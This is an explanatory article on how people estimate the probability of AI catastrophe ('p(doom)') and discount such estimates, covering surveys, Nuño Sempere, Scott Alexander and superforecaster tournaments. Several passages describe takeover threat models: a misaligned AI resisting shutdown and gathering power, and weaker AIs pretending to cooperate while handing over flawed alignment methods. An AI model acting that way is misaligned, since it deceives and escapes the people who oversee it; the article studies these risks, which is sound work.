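# Lowering estimates of AI catastrophe for unknown unknowns and future paradigm shifts

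## What an estimate of AI catastrophe is, and what it means to discount one

AI catastrophe refers to outcomes in which artificial intelligence does humanity enormous or irreversible harm. For example, everyone might die, people might permanently lose control of their future, or at least a tenth of the world's population might die. Researchers, company executives and forecasters estimate the probability of such outcomes. A person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), though people haven't agreed on which outcome or date the term refers to. Many of these people reach a high number by following an argument and then discount it, meaning that they report a lower number because the argument may have missed something or because developers may come to build AI in another way. Discounting can be good reasoning or a way to avoid an uncomfortable number.

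Until recently, mostly specialists made such estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The post drew a strong reaction, and the economist Tim Harford wrote in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that p(doom) was "suddenly mainstream".

The argument behind the high estimates is roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work, including AI research. Developers train these systems rather than writing in their goals line by line, so the resulting goals may differ from the ones they intended. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.) A system with other goals has a reason to resist shutdown, since it achieves nothing once it is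 off, and to gather money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal. If it is also far more capable than the people trying to stop it, they lose control and may never regain it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes both this route to disaster and a separate one, in which an AI does what its users want and helps them get a weapon.

People disagree widely about how strong the argument is. According to a critical reply, *Against "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the conclusion of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as close to certain, about as obvious as that a human would lose at chess to a top chess program. The 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) claim only "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

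### Numbers that do not compare

Scribner collected some current estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, between 10% and 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, between 10% and 20%. Some of this spread is disagreement over one quantity, but some may arise because people are estimating different things, since a p(doom) on its own specifies neither a measurable outcome nor a deadline. Philip Tetlock, who has spent a career studying forecasts, says a forecast needs both, according to Harford.

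An estimate of AI catastrophe depends on which outcome it covers. Scribner reports Amodei's range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the top of that range as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a much grimmer claim. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that in an earlier forecasting study, AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of the century, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI. Their estimate for catastrophe was four times their estimate for extinction.

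One careful person can produce the same spread. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a set of guesses in 2023. They included a 22% chance that AI takes over, an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Any of the three could circulate as "Christiano's p(doom)". (Christiano has since warned about the near term in particular, and now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).)

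The hardest case to classify is a future in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but AI systems permanently make every important decision. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. A commenter in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that it can still count as an existential risk as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term. Other definitions are far narrower. One forecasting study would exclude even permanent AI rule over eight billion healthy people, because it counted only extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, who worked on the study, explains that such a collapse meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years.

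Some estimates also leave out causes of catastrophe. The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares puts p(doom) at 2.6%, but that figure covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, so it is less dismissive than it sounds. The same writer puts the chance of AI leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at maybe 8%.

Then there are the date and the conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. The outcome was a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for a world of slow progress, where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and for one of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. These are their medians, along with the ones they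 gave without any assumption about progress:

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 125, with one panel and one definition of catastrophe.

Estimates of AI catastrophe often depend on conditions that are easy to miss. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. A reader could fully agree with it and still put only a moderate probability on everyone dying, because they expect governments to ban the technology first. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans themselves build at 15%, and at something like 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. That 50% doesn't conflict with another person's estimate of 15% if theirs takes prevention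 efforts into account.

### What the people who work on the problem say

A survey from February 2026 avoids some of this because everyone estimated the probability of the same outcome, human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The respondents attended that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The mean is higher than the median because of a long tail of high answers, including nine of 70% or more.

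Even respondents answering the same question understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment as long as the preferences humans hold after reflection still had a major influence on it.

The larger worry is selection, because people who find the argument for catastrophe weak seldom make a career of preventing it and are seldom invited to such a summit. One critic of the results complained that the organisers chose guests partly for agreement with a particular cluster of views and then gave them memos to read. The organisers' side replied that the first point was partly right, since the event was about existential risk, but that the second was overblown, since many attendees had probably answered before they read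 much. The survey is decent evidence of what people in this line of work believe, but as evidence of the risk itself it needs a large correction for selection, and nobody knows how large. Its 25% also can't be compared directly with the 5% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2100, because people can lose control permanently without a tenth of them dying.

### Two numbers in one head

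The survey question also did not specify whether respondents should give their inside view or their all-things-considered estimate. An inside view is the probability a person gets by following their own argument or model. An all-things-considered estimate also accounts for possible error in that argument or model and for what other people think.

When a student checks a long proof and every step looks right, the theorem is certain on the inside view. But the student remembers that about one in ten of their proofs turned out to have a hole, and so is less than certain that the theorem is true. How much less depends on how likely the theorem is to be true even if this proof is flawed.

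People who state a p(doom) often don't say whether it is their inside view or their all-things-considered estimate. *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study that ran from March 2023 to February 2024, dealt with this by asking participants not to defer to others' opinions, so it collected inside views. An online discussion, *When people ask for your P(doom)*, used "betting odds" for the all-things-considered estimate, which is an awkward name here because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that everyone dies. In that discussion, the safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the number Shah gives is an inside view, and that Shah's all-things-considered estimate is pretty similar. Another participant often gives neither estimate, but a "signaling answer" that depends on who is asking.

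For some people, the inside view and the all-things-considered estimate are far apart. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an earlier calculation in which an inside view of about 37.5% fell to an all-things-considered estimate of 3.38%. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could put the same person in either camp. A reader who lowers a published estimate to account for model error may also be discounting it a second time. The 25% from the summit could be an inside view or an estimate that respondents had already discounted, but it is most likely a mixture.

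### The arithmetic

A simple formula separates the parts of a discount:

estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r

Here w is the probability that the argument for catastrophe is sound, p is the probability of catastrophe if it is sound, and r, the fallback probability, is the probability of catastrophe if it is not. The formula follows from ordinary probability theory and weights the risk in each case by how likely that case is. The result is meaningful only if p and r refer to the same outcome by the same date.

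Suppose the argument, taken at face value, gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. The forecaster thinks the argument is 70% likely to be sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it weren't. The estimate is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, a discount of 24 percentage points from 90%.

Subtracting the estimate from p gives the size of the discount in general:

discount = (1 − w) × (p − r)

A large discount therefore requires both serious doubt about the argument and a fallback, r, well below p. If r were also 90%, the estimate would not move even if the forecaster were sure that the argument was worthless. The right value of r is hard to determine, but it is rarely zero, if only because people can misuse an AI that remains under human control.

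The formula also means that the estimate cannot fall below w × p, its value when r is zero. In the example, that minimum is 63%. Someone whose argument gives 90% and who reports 10% must therefore think the argument is at least eight times as likely to be unsound as sound. That view may be reasonable, but it would be strange to hold it and still call the argument persuasive.

### Three different reasons

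People run together at least three reasons for discounting, and they work differently.

One reason to discount an estimate is that there may be considerations nobody has thought of, the unknown unknowns. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), describes the debate as layers, with the arguments that come to mind at once, then the usual rejoinders, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. Someone who finds the case for catastrophe convincing has only read up to some layer, and the layer that overturns the case may not exist yet. Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), argues that the arguments we see are a biased sample, because people discover and pass on some arguments more than others, and that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts make the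 conclusion less certain. Both points are reasons to lower w, but they don't give a value for r, and an unknown consideration could in principle make catastrophe more likely.

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic way developers build AI or make it safe, large enough that present arguments may no longer apply. A forecaster can allow for one without suspecting a mistake in the argument. The argument can be right about systems whose goals come out of training in ways nobody fully understands, but not apply if developers move to another kind of system before the dangerous stage. In the formula, w then has to mean the chance that the argument is sound and still applies when it matters, and r has to include the risk from whatever replaces today's methods, which could be lower or higher.

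A forecaster can also lower an estimate out of deference, moving towards other thoughtful people who have looked at much the same evidence and come out lower. This requires neither a gap in the argument nor a change in the technology. Deference can also raise an estimate, depending on whom the forecaster defers to. A person at 15% would go up by deferring to the summit's attendees and down by deferring to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. If those with lower estimates have already allowed for unknown unknowns, a forecaster who moves towards them and then separately subtracts for unknown unknowns counts the same doubt twice.

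For a discount to be principled, the forecaster should at least be able to say which reason for discounting applies and what the fallback estimate is. The same rule should apply to estimates that start out low, though people tend to skip this. A sceptic's argument might, if sound, put the risk at 1%. If that argument has the same 70% chance of being sound and the same 10% fallback, the estimate becomes 0.7% + 3%, or 3.7%, nearly four times the sceptic's original figure. Anyone who would lower the worried forecaster's estimate from 90% to 66% has to raise the sceptic's as well, or explain why the sceptic's argument deserves more trust.

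## Worried forecasters who lower their own estimates

Some of the most careful discounting comes from people who think AI might end humanity, including Nuño Sempere. Sempere runs Sentinel, which tries to spot large-scale risks early and respond to them. Sempere also forecasts with Samotsvety, a group that won a forecasting competition with a score about twice as good as the next team's. In the 2023 post on scepticism, Sempere calls the risk from AI important but thinks that a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes is "probably just incorrect".

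The post is a list of doubts more than a single argument. It targets a picture of AI risk that Sempere absorbed between 2016 and 2019 from a small circle of rationality and AI safety groups, and Sempere acknowledges that perhaps nobody holds it any more. Sempere also admits to starting with a feeling of unease and then trying to put it into words, which can easily turn into rationalising, but still wants to give the feeling some weight.

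### Sound steps and vague concepts

One argument for catastrophe is that an arbitrarily capable AI would be a great danger to humanity, and AI keeps getting more capable, so at some point it becomes a great danger. Sempere agrees but thinks this describes only where the process ends up, not how dangerous AI will be in ten or thirty years. The dangers may appear earlier in weaker forms that people could learn from. AI could also matter as much as the industrial revolution did and still leave people able to adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet.

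Sempere compares arguments about AI to the argument for Georgism, the proposal to fund government entirely from a tax on the value of land. The supply of land is fixed and a site's value doesn't depend on what its owner does, so taxing that value shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. But someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that may bring the inefficiency back. The economist David Friedman has also pointed out a problem with the incentives the tax creates. Each step of the argument still looks sound, but "land value" is a less exact idea than the argument needs. Sempere suspects the same of the concepts in arguments about AI, some of which people worked out with older designs in mind.

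The comparison supports a smaller discount than it might seem to. Measurement problems make a land tax worse in practice than in theory, but it could still be better than an income tax. Likewise, if "superintelligence" turns out to be a fuzzy concept, that is a reason to trust the argument less, but it doesn't make catastrophe unlikely.

Sempere also leans towards thinking that AI catastrophe is conjunctive, meaning that it requires several things to happen. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk into steps and multiplied their probabilities, the result was lower than many worried people expected. This could be because the method is biased towards low answers, or because catastrophe really does require many things to go wrong. Sempere gives some probability to each explanation, and complains of social pressure to accept only the first.

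### More effort on one side

Sempere is concerned about selection because a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. This concern doesn't depend on any view about how AI works. A fellow Samotsvety forecaster, whom Sempere quotes, compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have an answer ready for every common objection, and a fair-minded visitor would think they had won.

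A neuroscientist might doubt that bigger neural networks will be enough, and an engineer might find the field's progress slow, but neither is likely to spend years developing that reaction into a full argument. If they did, the case against AI catastrophe might be much closer in strength to the case for it.

Sempere has heard AI safety advocates remark that every newcomer has their own reason for rejecting the argument, so the advocates have to persuade each one individually. Suppose ten newcomers raise ten different objections, and each objection still has a 10% chance of being right after the advocate has answered it. All ten newcomers might reasonably accept the argument. But if the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A correct objection might only weaken the case, so this isn't a 65% chance that the case fails, but the advocate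 still shouldn't be very confident after persuading all ten.

The selection argument applies to true views as well. The same forecaster gives the example of evolution, whose defenders also built up large collections of answers to creationists, and were right. So selection is a reason to put less weight on the feeling that one side keeps winning the debate, but it doesn't show which side is right.

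A research communications employee at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied that selection matters less as a field ages. Searching ten times harder, the employee argued, makes a big difference to which side finds the tenth argument but much less to which side finds the thousandth. Sempere answered that no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" was paying anyone to argue the opposite.

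The same person warned Sempere that a sceptic could dismiss anything worried people write. If they mostly give arguments for worry, the sceptic can accuse them of filtering the evidence, and if they give equal numbers of arguments on both sides, the sceptic can conclude that they aren't really so worried. Sempere replied that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still count, and that only weak or fuzzy arguments would lose most of their force. This is a good answer, and it implies that the discount for selection should shrink as the evidence about AI becomes more experimental.

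Sempere's last reason for distrust comes from personal experience. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous, and Sempere suspects social pressure. Sempere also helped at a rationality summer camp for young people, and came to think that taking people out of their normal lives makes them much easier to persuade, whether or not the ideas are right. Sempere therefore gives less weight to arguments from some people in that circle, but doesn't expect the experience to generalise. This experience probably shouldn't sway someone who has only read the arguments.

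### Inside and outside the model

Sempere has a weak impression that some of the most worried people stop at the inside view and never form an all-things-considered estimate.

To make the step explicit, Sempere suggested that Samotsvety's forecasters answer these questions:

- What probability does the model give?
- Is the model roughly correct?
- Are its concepts robust enough to support a chain of inferences?
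- Will its implicit assumptions hold?
- What is the probability of existential catastrophe if the model is not correct?

In the formula estimate = w × p + (1 − w) × r, the answer to the first question is p, the answers to the three questions about the model determine w, and the answer to the last question is r, the fallback probability. Forecasters who use the list have to state a fallback, but Sempere doesn't answer the questions, so readers can't reconstruct Sempere's own estimate.

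Sempere says that unknown unknowns mostly delay advanced AI, because a pandemic or a nuclear war, for example, could disrupt the supply chains AI depends on. Some unknowns could speed it up, but the higher someone's probability is, the more unknown unknowns should pull it towards 50%.

Pulling a high estimate towards 50% can't bring it down to Sempere's own, which is about 10%, even if 50% is the right fallback. If a forecaster's argument gives 80% and they think it is 70% likely to be sound, a 50% fallback lowers their estimate to 71%. If they had no faith in the argument at all, their estimate would fall only to 50%. Sempere states the rule only for high probabilities, but if it were applied to 10% with the same 70% trust in the argument, it would raise the estimate to 22%.

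### What Sempere's numbers imply

Sempere gives about a 40% chance that it will be possible and financially feasible by 2070 to build advanced AI systems that seek power, and about a 10% chance of "doom". The post doesn't define doom exactly, but its subject is existential risk, and some of its lists of steps end in human extinction.

Suppose that both numbers have the same 2070 deadline and that nearly all of the doom comes from such systems. Then the chance of doom if people can build them is

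10% ÷ 40% = 25%.

Sempere's estimate of a 25% chance of doom given advanced AI is grim for a sceptic. Much of the gap between Sempere's overall estimate and the ones Sempere criticises comes from timing. For example, someone who puts doom by 2070 at 80% and is 95% sure that such AI will be feasible by then must put doom given such AI at about 84%. Their overall estimate is eight times Sempere's 10%. Timing accounts for a factor of about 2.4 (95% against 40%) and the danger of the AI itself for a factor of about 3.4 (84% against 25%).

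An estimate that is low because of timing goes up when AI arrives faster than expected. For example, raising the 40% to 95% while keeping the 25% fixed makes the chance of doom 0.95 × 25%, or about 24%. That is more than double the original figure, even though the difficulty of controlling AI hasn't changed. In practice the 25% might change too. Faster progress would raise it by leaving less time to prepare, while experience with AI systems that turned out to be easy to direct would lower it. Anyone who quotes Sempere's 10% today should check whether they also share the 40%.

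Sempere doesn't think the gap between 10% and the higher estimates matters very much in practice. The gap makes Sempere a little more concerned about risks other than AI, and more in favor of measures such as bunkers, which could help against dangers nobody has predicted.

### Sempere's later writing

Sempere's later remarks are more about how to think about such risks than about the number. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published its forecasters' estimates of what might kill more than a million people in one year during the following decade. The estimate for AI was 10%, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 40%. That many deaths would be a much milder outcome than doom, and the figures are the group's, not Sempere's, so the matching 10% is a coincidence.

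The same forecasters gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning any cause missing from their list. They gave higher figures only to war (23%) and natural pandemics (22%). In these forecasts unknown unknowns are a large source of danger, whereas in Sempere's post they mostly delay AI. Both can be true, since an unforeseen disaster can kill millions and also delay advanced AI. But a forecaster who lowers an estimate of AI catastrophe because of unforeseen disasters shouldn't feel much safer overall.

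The problem of unlisted possibilities came up again two months later in Sempere's (2024) *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, which considers what to do if the truth isn't among the hypotheses one has thought of. Listing many more hypotheses tends to become messy or too abstract, and watching events closely enough to generate new ones takes a lot of resources. Another option, which also takes a lot of resources, is to accept that there will be unknowns and invest in acting quickly when they appear. Sentinel's work looks a lot like that option.

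On AI, Sempere (2025) wrote that some people want particular threat models to be right and so "bend evidence to fit their notions". This extends the selection worry to how people read evidence. An earlier post that year said of humans losing control that "Paraguay does not rule the world, and yet it does fine". The point is partly fair, because being weaker than others isn't the same as being destroyed by them. But Paraguay's neighbours are also human and gain from trading with it, and it still lost a large part of its population in a war with three of them in the 1860s. In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, Sempere responded to the claim that people with a very low p(doom) don't understand the alignment problem by adding that they might "disagree with the frame", but none of these remarks replaces the 10% estimate.

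### Scott Alexander's 33% and 20%

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also takes the danger seriously and stops well short of near-certainty, but reaches that view mostly by argument. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 33%, but admitted to going back and forth a lot. Other estimates Alexander listed from the time ranged from 2%, for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to above 90%, for Yudkowsky.

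In 2023, Alexander expected weaker AIs to provide help before any AI could kill everyone. To kill everyone, an AI would have to invent its weapons in secret while people tried to stop it. Many generations of weaker AIs should come first, including some as clever as the greatest human scientists. People could run millions of these, give them all the computing power and data they need, and set them to work on alignment or defences.

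The argument fails if some of the weaker AIs are only pretending to cooperate, since they could hand over an alignment method that looks convincing but doesn't work. For Alexander, which of the two stories is right depends on several things, including how single-minded the weaker AIs are, whether people can check a solution they couldn't have invented, and whether AI improves gradually or in a jump. He reaches his 33% estimate by weighing these. It is an inside view, and he doesn't lower it for unknown unknowns.

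In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. By June 2026, Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point would want to eliminate humanity, given what companies were doing at the time. The estimate would be 50% if companies took only the safety measures that normal business incentives encourage.

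The 30 percentage points between those figures are Alexander's credit for safety work, not a discount for possible error. Much as in 2023, Alexander thinks AIs no smarter than top human researchers might solve alignment if there were millions of them. Alexander is also encouraged that today's language models seem friendly and appear to understand human values.

People who quote the 20% often leave out what comes next. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or they might serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a bioweapon or nuclear war might intervene on the way to superintelligence. The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases that escape the worse outcome, so it adds 24 points:

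| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity | | 20% |
| They don't, but something else permanently curtails human potential | 80% × 30% | 24% |
| Either of these | 20% + 24% | 44% |

Alexander's estimate comes to 44% if AI catastrophe is defined broadly. This isn't comparable with Sempere's 10% by 2070, because Alexander's figures are conditional on AI passing the point of no return, with no deadline for when that happens.

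### Where Alexander's doubt enters

Alexander applies his allowance for being badly wrong to timing. His 2026 Astral Codex Ten post gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves the remaining 25% for later dates, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because of the outside view, since some smart people expect AI to change the world slowly.

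None of this lowers the 20%, which would still apply if AI took until 2080 to pass the point of no return. Sempere's estimate does fall, because it only counts risk up to 2070 and every year of expected delay pushes some of the risk past that date. If two people had the same doubts about timing, only the one whose estimate has a deadline would report a lower number because of them.

Alexander tries to use the outside view on safety, but it doesn't change the estimate. Most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than Alexander, while most other AI experts and ordinary people are more optimistic, and common sense also supports a more optimistic view. Alexander gives the two sides about equal weight as evidence, so they cancel out. This is still deference, since Alexander took other people's views into account.

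The balance looks a bit too convenient, though. Alexander also suspects the optimism comes from not understanding alignment techniques well enough to see their flaws. Someone who believes this about their own optimism has a reason to raise their estimate, unless they think common sense is right about the flaws for reasons the specialists have missed.

It is also unclear whether allowing for the chance of being fundamentally wrong about safety would lower the estimate. Suppose Alexander put that chance at 20%. If his estimate of catastrophe in that case were 10%, his overall estimate would drop from 20% to 18%. If it were 50%, his overall estimate would rise to 26%.

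Alexander is unusually open about deciding not to lower a 20% estimate. The 2026 post gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. Multiplying 20% by the 60% chance of no such pause would give 12%, but Alexander keeps the 20%, partly because a pause would mostly delay the danger and partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already going well. The second reason is sound, because if the worlds with a pause were safer to begin with, the worlds without one are more dangerous than average, and multiplying the 20% average by 60% overstates how much the pause helps.

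Alexander thinks the real figures are a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below it once he accounts for the chance of one, and he rounds both to 20%. He admits he might be attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low. Rounding 18% to 20% does little harm. The larger worry is that a forecaster can keep a familiar number while the reasons behind it change, and readers then can't learn much from it about what the forecaster believes.

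### Deferring at a discount

An employee of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, described a simpler method in a reply to Sempere's post. They listen to people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates, and find those people's arguments pretty persuasive, which brings them to a lower but still "middlingly high" probability. Then they "defer at a discount", lowering everything because of worries like Sempere's, and end up near a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century.

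They also doubted that Sempere's post should change the estimates of people already near 5%, because such people had probably allowed for much of its argument. That is right, since adjusting again could count the same doubt twice.

The size of the cut is harder to defend. If "middlingly high" means 30%, lowering it to 5% means giving that 30% a weight of at most one sixth, which is very little for arguments they found pretty persuasive. Another commenter suspected that 5% often just means "can't rule it out", and asked why anyone would settle on 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000. To answer that, a forecaster would need to have worked out a weight and a fallback estimate instead of lowering the number by feel.

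The 80,000 Hours employee also noticed that the method rewards exaggeration. If readers cut every expert's estimate to a quarter, an expert who believes 40% and says so leaves them at 10%. To get them to 20%, the expert has to say 80%. Once readers notice the exaggeration, they will cut estimates further, and the experts who reported honestly all along will have the least influence.

The commenter who asked about the 5% agreed that this incentive could exist but didn't see experts acting on it. Experts also face pressure to lower their estimates, as Alexander's preference for a number that doesn't sound too high suggests. If some experts exaggerate and others tone their numbers down, no single discount can correct for both. A reader does better to discount particular steps in an expert's argument, because announcing a higher number doesn't make a weak step stronger.

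## Superforecasters' low estimates and their record on AI

Sempere and Alexander both start from the argument for AI catastrophe and ask how far to trust it. Many superforecasters instead start with how often predicted disasters have happened, and raise their estimate above that rate only on strong evidence. Their low estimates therefore don't come from discounting a higher one.

### The case for starting low

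People often predict disasters that never come. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had reason to worry, since population was growing quickly and farmland wasn't, but he didn't account for how people would respond. Farmers planted higher-yielding crops, and famine on that scale never arrived. Sceptics of AI catastrophe expect something similar. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, they tend to think that change comes gradually and that the world is resilient.

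The historical record also supports their low estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* pointed out that nobody has built a technology that could kill everyone (assuming that nuclear war and engineered pandemics would leave survivors), that no technology that can kill millions has been cheap and easy to copy, and that no supply chain has run from end to end without people. A sceptic can cite this record without saying which step of the argument for catastrophe fails, while a worried person has to explain why the future will be different.

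Another commenter thought this was more than a matter of burden of proof, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and someone who wants the truth should mostly avoid positions that need them. If such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good predictive records, that is a strong sign that it isn't one of the exceptions. The commenter pointed to philosophy, where many arguments with plausible premises convince their inventors and few other people.

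The lower a forecaster's starting estimate, the stronger the evidence they need to raise it. To go from 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 20% (odds of 1 to 4), they need evidence about 250 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. If they start at 1%, evidence about 25 times as likely is enough. A persuasive argument is rarely strong enough evidence to justify a 250-fold change in the odds, because people also write persuasive arguments for things that don't happen. But the forecaster also has to justify the starting estimate, which depends on which past cases they count.

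### The 2022 tournament

The best-known low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

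Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
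| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI. For extinction, they gave AI 0.38% and nuclear weapons 0.074%. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, so their low estimates didn't mean they thought AI could be ignored.

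Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in debate, although both had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

People who were better at predicting the other participants' answers also gave lower risks, which seems to favour the low estimates. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. But superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may partly reflect how well they know the group.

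The superforecasters' estimate can be written as w × p + (1 − w) × r, where w is the chance that the argument for catastrophe is sound, p is the chance of extinction by 2100 if it is, and r is the chance if it isn't. If p is 50%, an estimate of 0.38% means that w is at most 0.76%, or about 1 in 130. A forecaster who gives that estimate must therefore think that the argument is almost certainly wrong, or that extinction by 2100 is much less likely than 50% even if the argument is right. Finding the argument persuasive and then taking something off for unknown unknowns would not produce an estimate this low.

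### Why the forecasters went low

The teams recorded many specific doubts in written summaries of their discussions. One team called killing all but 5,000 people "incredibly difficult". Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. A third thought an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Forecasters expected the world's armed forces to fight back while an AI was still trying to take over mines and chip factories. Some doubted that people would let AI run critical systems at all.

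Several of these objections are much stronger against extinction than against a permanent loss of control. An AI that controlled every city but left remote areas such as the Sahara alone would not have caused extinction by the tournament's definition. The superforecasters' 0.38% is an estimate of extinction only, so quoting it as their p(doom) leaves out outcomes such as a permanent loss of control.

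Some forecasters also reasoned from the status quo. One team thought that killing nearly everyone would be very improbable on "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". Others pointed out that AI enthusiasts, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had promised human-level AI before and been wrong.

Unforeseen events play a small part in the arguments for low estimates. One team came closest to allowing for them when it argued that general AI would need "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts", and that nobody can predict well when breakthroughs will come. Another team expected states, criminals and protesters to attack AI systems and slow their development. These are reasons to expect advanced AI to arrive later, but not to expect it to be safer when it does. Some forecasters used the unknown to argue for more danger, answering the point about logistics by saying that an advanced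 AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet.

The summaries don't show how much each argument affected any forecaster's estimate. A forecaster could have started from a base rate and then found specific objections to justify it. But if unknown unknowns were the main reason for the low estimates, it is odd that the teams wrote so little about them.

To separate doubts about timing from doubts about danger, a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% in their original forecasts. For the experts it was 6%, compared with 2%. Doubts about timing therefore lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of about four, much less than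 the other doubts that kept it at 1% even with AGI.

### Eighty hours of disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. It found the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so neither group's median represents superforecasters or AI experts in general.

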